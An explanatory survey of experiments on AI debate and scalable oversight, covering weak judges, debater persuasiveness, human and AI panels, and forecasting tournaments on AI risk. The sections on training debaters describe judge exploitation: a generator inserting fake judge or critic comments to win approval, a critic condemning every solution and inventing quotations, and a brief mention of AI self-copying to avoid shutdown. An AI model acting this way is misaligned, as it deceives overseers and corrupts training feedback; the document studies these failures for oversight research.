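In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate works when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine sets of questions, only three of which had a text that the judge couldn't see. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models of varying ability. When the text was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all four did better reading the text themselves than judging a debate.

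On the mathematics, logic and general knowledge questions, where the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate made the weakest judge less accurate and GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate. It made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself. Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat.

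Hidden text therefore explains much of the difference between these results. If the question is why a character left Mars, a judge who hasn't read the story learns the answer from one quotation in which the character gives the reason, and hardly needs the rest of the debate. A judge who can read the story gains only if the debaters help them understand it. Helping judges find evidence is still useful, since a council member who has to vote on Diablo Canyon hasn't read 5,000 references. But AI developers also need judges to assess reasoning that they couldn't have produced themselves, and an experiment with hidden text provides less evidence about whether debate helps them do that.

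Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI argued for an answer it chose itself, which was right 84% of the time on the text questions with nothing hidden. When the AI chose the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often if an opponent replied than if the AI argued alone. When it chose the right one, the opponent made judges somewhat less accurate. These effects can cancel out. If an opponent helps judges catch an extra 20% of the wrong answers but makes them reject an extra 4% of the right ones, the judges gain about 3.2 correct verdicts per hundred questions and lose about 3.4. A developer might still prefer the debate, because training an AI on ratings that reward its mistakes would reinforce those mistakes.

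### Whether persuasive debaters help or mislead

If debaters learn to persuade, judges could become less accurate as the debaters improve. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament among 20 AI debaters, made from four models by varying how many drafts each debater wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. They rated the debaters using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. The ratings depended only on the judge's votes, so they measured persuasiveness, not accuracy.

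Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and that this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. They then had copies of the same debater argue with each other over new questions, and judges were right more often when the debater was more persuasive.

With consultants, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell toward 50% as the consultants became more persuasive. A consultant who always won would hold it at exactly 50%. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to argue well for correct answers during their original training, so selecting among drafts mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones. In a debate, the opponent presumably improves too and can expose more of the weak points.

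Kenton and colleagues repeated the test on a wider range of questions and found a smaller effect. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate on questions with text hidden from the judge, but there was no clear trend on the other questions. Both teams also used models that developers had trained to be honest, which may have argued half-heartedly for false answers. Picking the best of 16 drafts is also a weaker way to make a debater persuasive than training it on thousands of verdicts.

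### Judges who already hold opposing views

People are more likely to have firm opinions about COVID-19 than about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics to judge claims about it. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. The AI debaters and advisers could cite reference sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

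| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report a 15.2% improvement for mainstream judges. This is the gap between the two final scores, and about half of it exists because the adviser made these judges less accurate. Among sceptics, the gap was only 4.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

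Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges, and the two groups differed mainly in how they handled a single adviser. Overall, judges gave the right final answer about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for it and 37% when the adviser argued against it. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges switched to the wrong answer 60% of the time and sceptics 39%. People who doubt official advice may also doubt an AI adviser, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

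The study had no group that read the reference sources without a debate, so some of the seven points may come from the evidence the debaters cited, as in the experiments with hidden stories.

Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people. When the researchers told it to answer as if it were one of the participants, with that person's age, politics and views on COVID-19, and let the debaters see this profile, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. They consider this promising for AI supervision. However, a model may already know many of the facts in dispute, so its accuracy after a debate is weaker evidence of the debate's effect than a person's.

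### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hiding any information from the AI judges. One AI, the proposer, proposed a solution to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which involves working out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. A critic, a copy of the same model, said whether it thought the solution was right and why. The judge, a weaker model, saw the problem, the solution and the debate, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

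The table shows debate's lead over this baseline in macro-F1, which counts success on right and wrong solutions equally. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a reviewed set of correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debate's lead | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
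| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The debaters were better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairings, but debate helped only in the three where the critic was also better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, and the judges tended to stop checking once a critic appeared and to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

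Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a better critic and a judge who checks what the critic says. But both were missing in the two failures, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, since the larger Qwen pairing's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

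In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Having more to read doesn't fully explain this, because adding a second independent adviser on the programming problems did not close the gap with debate. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, double consultancy closed most of the gap, but the two advisers argued for opposite answers.

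The judges who benefited scored within three points of the critic itself, so a developer who trusted the critic could have just asked for its opinion. A judge is needed because the critic might be lying or mistaken, but Elasky and colleagues let their critics say whatever they believed. They showed that a weaker judge can make use of a sincere critic, but did not test whether a dishonest one would mislead it.

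Later rebuttals had no measurable effect. Judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw them. Khan and colleagues also found no clear benefit from extra rounds, as did Kenton and colleagues in 2024. But in a later experiment where they trained the debaters, Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds helped more when they deliberately weakened the judge.

In theory, extra rounds of debate help judges by narrowing a huge argument to one small point. In these experiments, the whole argument was short enough to read, and the later speeches mostly returned to the same points. Extra rounds might matter much more for a claim whose full defence is far too long for a judge to read.

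### People reading about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people's mistaken beliefs about technology. Each person either read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single copy. The rise with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), even after a correction for the number of tests.

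Besides the groups' different starting points, another reason for caution is that the debate readers' final score was not far above guessing. They got 53 of 92 questions right, and answering by coin toss would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

The published results are broken down by initial belief, which allows a fairer comparison. Before the debate, the researchers asked everyone a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist.

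| Initial belief about the topic | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Incorrect | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

Among people whose initial beliefs were correct, accuracy started out almost equal in the two conditions, and those who read a debate ended up 12 points more accurate. With fewer than 50 people in each group, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Most of the overall gain came from people whose initial beliefs were incorrect. They had the most to gain from just guessing again, and their final accuracy was still slightly below 50%.

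Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions. People scored 58.4% on those questions, but the p-value after correction for multiple tests is 1.0, so the result provides no evidence that they did better than guessing. The researchers point out that the score is nearly the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had read about, but the scores would also be similar if debate had no effect on either group.

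The best evidence that the debates helped comes from two other groups in the same study, who also read a debate and answered the question before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group (127 people) and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other (105 people), although neither rise was significant by itself. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right after it.

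This ten-point gain is smaller than the 16 points in the headline result, but more convincing. The combined group started close to 50%, so guessing again would have raised its score by only a point or two, and 324 people guessing at random would almost never get 190 right. The debate readers also finished about ten points ahead of the people with a single adviser, but that lead could still be due to chance because only 80 people had an adviser.

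Confident judges were more often right. Across the debate readers and the group of 127, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% among people who were at least 75% confident. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, verdicts given with that much confidence after a debate were right 94% of the time and made up about two-thirds of all verdicts. Someone using debate for important decisions could act on the confident verdicts and investigate the rest by other means.

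AI judges benefited less than people. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, narrowly short of a statistically significant drop. Three other large models showed no significant change, and all three small open models became less accurate. Most of these AI judges already knew most of the answers. If a judge is already right on 85 of 100 questions, a debate can correct at most 15 answers but could mislead the judge on any of the other 85, so even a fairly good debate can lower the judge's accuracy.

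### Panels of judges

Several judges together might be more accurate than one unreliable judge. Carro and colleagues grouped 216 of their human participants into 72 panels of three, with all members of a panel having read the same debate. The researchers formed the panels after collecting everyone's answers, so the members never met. With a simple majority vote, the panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident members' votes counted more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

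The statistical effect of combining votes can explain most of this advantage over individual judges. If each of three people has a 58.6% chance of being right and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be right about 63% of the time. The extra benefit of weighting votes by confidence is even less certain, since it comes from just two panels (47 correct out of 72 instead of 45). Still, voting takes little extra effort if several people are going to read the debate anyway.

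Talking did not significantly improve accuracy in either group. The group of 127 discussed the question in small online chats for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In the group of 105, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and again confidence rose without a significant change in accuracy. Heath and Gonzalez had found the same pattern in people who discussed sports predictions.

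Carro and colleagues also set up panels of AI judges. In the uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed some copies to hold the correct general belief about the topic and the others to hold the incorrect one, then had them read the debate and discuss it. The mixed panels combined several models with different personal profiles. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion.

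| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Mistaken minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave way more often than judges with the wrong one, even though they had been more confident before the discussion. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers may have been more persuasive, which would count against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that judges told to hold a false belief may have followed that instruction more stubbornly. The difference between the two groups of judges was not statistically significant once the researchers took confidence into account (p = 0.22).

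Mixed panels became more accurate after discussion, although their difference from uniform panels was statistically clear only for panels of seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. The study can't show whether the different models or the different profiles made the mixed panels better. Making panels larger did not reliably improve accuracy.

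Requiring panels of three copies of the same judge to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Among panels in which most judges started with the correct belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, because some correct majorities gave in to a single mistaken judge. A majority vote would have kept those correct verdicts.

### What predicts a gain

Across these studies, the best predictor of a gain in accuracy is whether the debaters can give the judge something useful that the judge doesn't already have. The table compares judges with and without a debate. In the last three rows, the same judges answered before and after the debate.

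| Experiment | What the debate could add | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Arguments about a story the judge could read | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Khan and colleagues, people | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | Arguments that cited research | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, three groups of people combined | Facts about unfamiliar technology | 48.5% | 58.6% |
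| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Facts the judge mostly knew | 85.3% | 79.0% |

It also seems to matter whether the judge can check what the debaters provide. Khan and colleagues' judges knew that the marked quotations were real. The researchers point out that without that guarantee, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no source text to quote, so readers had to decide which claimed facts to believe. This may partly explain their smaller gain, although the questions and debaters were different too.

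Debate appears to work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge couldn't make use of the debates, and their strongest had nothing to learn from copies of itself. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern among their AI judges. Human judges only partly fit this pattern, because they knew least about the topics and still benefited. Debate can make up for a judge's lack of knowledge more easily than for difficulty following an argument.

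By this reasoning, the hundred readers of the Diablo Canyon debate should gain most from documents they hadn't seen and can check, such as the schedule for new batteries. They should gain less from an argument about how fast demand will grow, unless one debater can forecast demand better than they can. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic beats the unaided judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before relying on a debate. Nobody can yet make those measurements for California's future emissions, but the organisers could make them for nuclear plants that have already closed.

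## What happens when debaters are trained to win the judge's vote

In most of these experiments, researchers only compared the judge's verdict with the answer key and did not train the debaters on it. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, the verdict is also the debaters' reward during training. The reward comes from the judge because a developer with an answer key would not need a debate and could reward right answers directly. Debaters can get more reward by being right more often or by learning which wrong answers the judge accepts, which is called judge exploitation and is a form of what AI researchers call reward hacking.

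Random mistakes by the judge do limited harm, because they favour no particular way of answering. Systematic mistakes are worse, for example when a model can answer in either a careful or a confident style and the judge is too easily impressed by confidence.

| Out of 200 answers | Careful style | Confident style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 140 | 120 |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 119 | 108 |
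| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 21 | 72 |
| All answers the judge accepts | 140 | 180 |

Training will push the model towards the confident style, which wins 180 times instead of 140. Accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, and the correlation between verdict and truth (the Matthews coefficient) falls from 0.5 to zero. A developer who saw only the rising reward would think training was going well.

The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses this limit to predict where exploitation can occur. A model that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points of approval by fooling the judge, so the danger is greatest on hard tasks, where developers also most need a judge. Software can check many answers in mathematics and programming, but not whether a research plan is sensible.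 People can't keep up either. Kenton and colleagues note that one attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (word fragments). They expect developers to use each generation of AI to judge the next, which would make the judge weaker than the model in training.

### Training on hidden stories

Arnesen and colleagues provided the first good evidence that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The model first imitated transcripts of earlier debates. It then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side and was trained to favour the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo adjusted using human verdicts. Before the adjustment, it agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time.

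Training debaters to win the judge's vote raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. Even with double consultancy, judges did not become more accurate as the consultants became more skilled.

The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment can't show whether training would improve the answers a model chooses for itself. Some of the gain may have come from debaters choosing better quotations, which helps less when the judge can read the story.

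### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported on training in which the AI chose its own answers and hid no source text from the judge. They used competition mathematics problems with an answer key, but did not use it to reward the debaters. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, the generator, who wrote a solution, and Bob, the critic, who read it and argued against it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether Alice's final answer was right. This judge was not trained, and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Alice began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

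The judge voted eight times on each debate. If six votes accepted Alice's answer, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned the remaining 0.25. As in Irving and colleagues' original plan, only Alice's first answer matters after training, so Kenton and colleagues don't require Bob to be honest. They compare him to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts, and they count the training as a success if the pressure from Bob improves Alice's solutions.

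For comparison, they trained the same model with the judge but no critic, and with rewards based on the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems held back from training | Judge's reliability during training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% | Held for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | No judge |

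The critic added only about two points to peak accuracy, though this closed 45% of the gap to the result with the true answers. It made a bigger difference after the peak, when the judge without a critic accepted more and more of Alice's answers while fewer of them were right. Alice had learned to insert comments written as if she were the judge or Bob, and 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, Alice didn't develop these habits and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

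Comparing peak accuracy favors the model without a critic, because the researchers used the answer key to find each run's peak. A developer who has no answer key could easily train past the peak without noticing, and would lose far more accuracy by doing so if the model had no critic.

The two-point difference is less certain than it looks. The researchers had three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the true answers. They calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this figure is too high because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch went towards Alice's solutions. Slower training could delay exploitation even if the critic had no effect, so a useful comparison would be a model trained equally slowly without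 a critic.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Exploitation then began sooner. Adding a critic slowed it, and letting Alice answer the critic slowed it further. With both additions, Alice's accuracy nearly matched what she had achieved with the stronger judge and a critic. In the debates, Bob often invented quotations, and Alice replied with accusations in capital letters.

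The rewards influenced the debaters more than the instructions did. In some runs, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, but she soon learned to ignore this, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They also told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and they wanted him to follow this instruction. He often did early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded, because conceding earned him no reward.

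### Why the critic needed a word limit

All these results depend on a word limit on Bob's critiques. In early runs without it, his critiques grew much longer, the judge sided with him on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

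The limit also restricts honest criticism. If Alice makes a subtle mistake in the middle of a long proof, Bob may not be able to explain it in 150 words. A longer limit would help, but it would also give him more room to mislead the judge.

A further experiment suggests that Bob has more trouble getting the judge to reject a wrong answer than recognising one. The researchers froze Alice and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to say correctly whether her solution was right when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy for him to learn from.

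### Why similar experiments disagree

Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a less reassuring result. They trained a Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with a smaller Llama model as the judge. The proposer's answers improved and ended up better than those of a model trained without a critic. But the judge became much less accurate. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

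The proposer's answers can improve while the judge gets worse, because the proposer only has to be more likely to win reward when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones at first, but only 20% and 5% later. If three-quarters of the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from about 83% to 39%. But a right solution is now four times as likely as a wrong one to be accepted, up from 2.25 times. This might satisfy a developer who wants only the proposer's answers, but anyone who relied on the judge's verdicts would be misled most of the time.

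Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, so the team had restricted the length of the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. Easy problems also give the critic more reason to mislead the judge, because it can win honestly only when a solution is wrong. If 35 of every 100 solutions are wrong, the critic can win 35 times honestly, but if only five are wrong, it must mislead the judge to win more than five times. This suggests that a critic's incentive to be honest will weaken as the generator improves, even on problems that were hard at first.

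The strength of the models probably also matters. A capable critic can find real errors, and a capable judge can check whether an alleged error exists. When the other team used a stronger judge, that judge also began to reject correct solutions, but more gradually. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that, without training, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers.

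However, Kenton and colleagues' critic came to dominate on the harder problems when it had no word limit. The other team allowed several hundred words per turn and described only one set of runs, so the length of the critiques may explain as much of the difference as the problems or the models do.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies the supervision of AI, used a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, the group had a model write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It then calculated which solutions a weaker judge would favour if each side could choose the best of several drafts. Suppose the judge gives one solution a 90% chance of being right before any critique and 30% after the strongest critique, while another solution goes from 80% to 60%. A generator would choose the first solution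 if it faced only the judge, but the second if it also faced a critic, because the judge would rate the second higher after the critiques.

On the programming problems, choosing solutions only to please the judge increased approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Letting Alice reply to the critic helped further on programming and puzzles, but made the formal proofs worse. Surprisingly, choosing the critic's strongest drafts worked no better than using its ordinary ones.

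That seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a fixed critic was no better than none. The difference may be because training changes the generator much more than choosing among ten or twenty drafts can. Over a long training run, a generator might learn to get round a fixed critic's usual objections. Arcadia Alignment also suggest that their questions may have been too easy, or the selection too mild, for a stronger critic to matter. Their critics also couldn't reason in private, so they sometimes reported several errors that weren't there before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them.

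### Juries with different weaknesses

Replacing the AI judge with a person would not remove the problem, because presentation alone can shift human verdicts. In an experiment with 369 people, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that a side's presentation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points in that side's favour, whether it was right or wrong.

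In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) instead propose diverse juries. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a group whose members make different errors would be harder to exploit.

Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of the claims that might come up, and a debater can steer the argument towards one of them. If three judges are each wrong about 10% of claims, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about only 2.8% of claims. With seven such judges, that falls to about 0.3%. But if all the judges are wrong about the same claims, the majority will be wrong about 10% however many judges there are. Kenton and colleagues' judge voted eight times on each solution, but all eight votes had the same weaknesses, and Alice still learned to exploit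 them when there was no critic.

Even with a diverse jury, a debater who can choose among a thousand claims would find about three that mislead most of the seven judges. Voudouris and colleagues therefore think it crucial to ask how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater could steer it to, as well as on average. Carro and colleagues ran a first test of parts of the proposal, but their debaters argued for assigned statements and had no chance to learn the panels' weaknesses. Nobody has yet shown that a diverse jury stays accurate while debaters train against it.

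### Checking against answers that earned no reward

Testing the debaters on new questions won't reveal whether they are exploiting the judge if the same judge marks the answers. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the reward without a critic rose on both the training problems and problems held back from training. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. So a trick that works on the training questions will probably also work on new ones.

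The developer has to compare the verdicts with right answers, and those answers must not have affected the debaters' rewards. They also shouldn't have influenced which version of the debaters the developer kept. If the developer tests twenty versions and keeps the best scorer, part of its score will be luck, so a fair estimate needs another set of questions. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70%, a developer would need about 1,250 different questions at each check.

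*When does debate help a weak judge?* explains that researchers start with programming and logic because they can check the rewards in those fields. But a judge that stays reliable on mathematics might still be easy to exploit on research proposals, where a plausible argument is harder to test.

For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller models and using, as a stand-in for the truth, the verdicts of a more powerful judge that plays no part in the training. This could reveal tricks that fool only the smaller judge, but not weaknesses both judges share. Michael and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers keep comparing AI judges with human ones, on new subjects and as the debaters improve. A single check soon goes out of date because further training can teach the debaters arguments the judge has never seen.

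If AI debaters trained this way took over the argument about Diablo Canyon, nuclear plants that have already closed would supply far fewer than 1,250 test questions. The organisers would also need questions based on other energy forecasts with known outcomes, and would have to keep all the test questions out of the debaters' training.

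## Questions without an answer key, and cases where agreement is the goal

California's emissions figures will eventually show which readers were right about the year after Diablo Canyon closes. Other questions, such as what the retirement age should be, have no published answer to check against, and predictions about the year 2100 can't be checked within the lifetimes of most people debating them. To test a debate tool on these questions, an evaluator needs a substitute for the missing answers.

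### Substitutes for an answer key

When a question has no answer key, the easiest substitute is to test the tool on similar questions that do. Most experiments on AI debate work this way, using questions about the plots of science-fiction stories, for instance, to stand in for the ones the researchers care about. However, questions with known answers tend to be smaller, nearer in time and less tied to values than the questions the evaluator cares about. For example, a tool might help readers only by showing them a decisive document, and an open question may not have one. An evaluator can partly check for this by testing a range of questions and seeing whether the benefit shrinks as the questions become more like the open one.

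Another option is to compare lay people's verdicts with later verdicts by experts. AI researchers call their version of this sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the system, and the specialists come in only at the end to judge the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model before doctors check it.

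In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues used exam and reading questions with known answers in place of the specialists. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results come from only four people per task, because the researchers left out a fifth who had done far better than the others without help.

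To test an argument map this way, researchers could ask council members to read it and give a verdict, then give a panel of engineers and economists a month to study the same question. The council members' score would measure how closely their verdicts matched the panel's. If the panel relied on an outdated forecast, a council member who noticed the problem would lose marks. The method also gives no clear score when experts disagree, and it can't be used when nobody is an expert.

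Experts who can't identify the right answer can often rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes scoring AI systems with these judgements, and the same arithmetic would work for human readers. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. Readers who answer wrongly will pick the ruled-out option a third of the time. If readers pick it on 10% of all questions, they are wrong on about 30%. But if the experts mostly rule out options that nobody would pick, readers will look more accurate than they are.

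An evaluator can also ask readers to restate each side's case and let the debaters decide whether the summaries are fair. This works even for questions of value, but it measures understanding rather than accuracy, as the comprehension tests of argument maps do.

Finally, the evaluator can ask for forecasts and wait to see whether they come true. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has done this with some of the hardest questions people argue about.

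### Forecasters who argued for months

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the four stages encouraged people to make accurate forecasts and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second aim is close to the standard of observer accuracy, since an explanation could succeed without bringing experts and superforecasters closer to agreement.

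The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their opinions, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note as evidence that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This is weak evidence about motives, because someone who sincerely expected the danger to come later would make the same forecasts.

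Scott Alexander and others suggested another possible explanation, that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Twenty-two people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and talking online and by video. Half were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100, and half were sceptical.

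| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
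| Chance of a severe bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts on the main question narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The discussion probably caused only part of that change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

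Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, yet their forecasts still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. This suggests that misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, and that the ability to restate both sides is a poor substitute for an answer key.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which here meant questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Even a good crux can have little effect. For example, a concerned participant might put the risk at 25% and think that some reassuring event has a 20% chance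 of happening by 2030. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, so they would have an 80% chance of becoming slightly more worried.

Scientists who have worked with their opponents describe similar results. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those surveyed said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. One respondent said the work had shown when each side's intuition holds.

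### What a reader could still learn

If agreement was the aim, both FRI projects largely failed, but a reader could still learn a good deal about the dispute from the record of the second. The two groups gave powerful AI almost the same chance of arriving by 2100, which might surprise a reader who assumed that sceptics doubt it ever will. They disagreed much more about what would follow and how soon. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. The reader would also know what to watch for, since the METR question mattered to both groups and the near-term economic effects of AI did not seem to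 matter much to either.

These results describe what the forecasters believe. The Forecasting Research Institute had to wait to find out whether they were right. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

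| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

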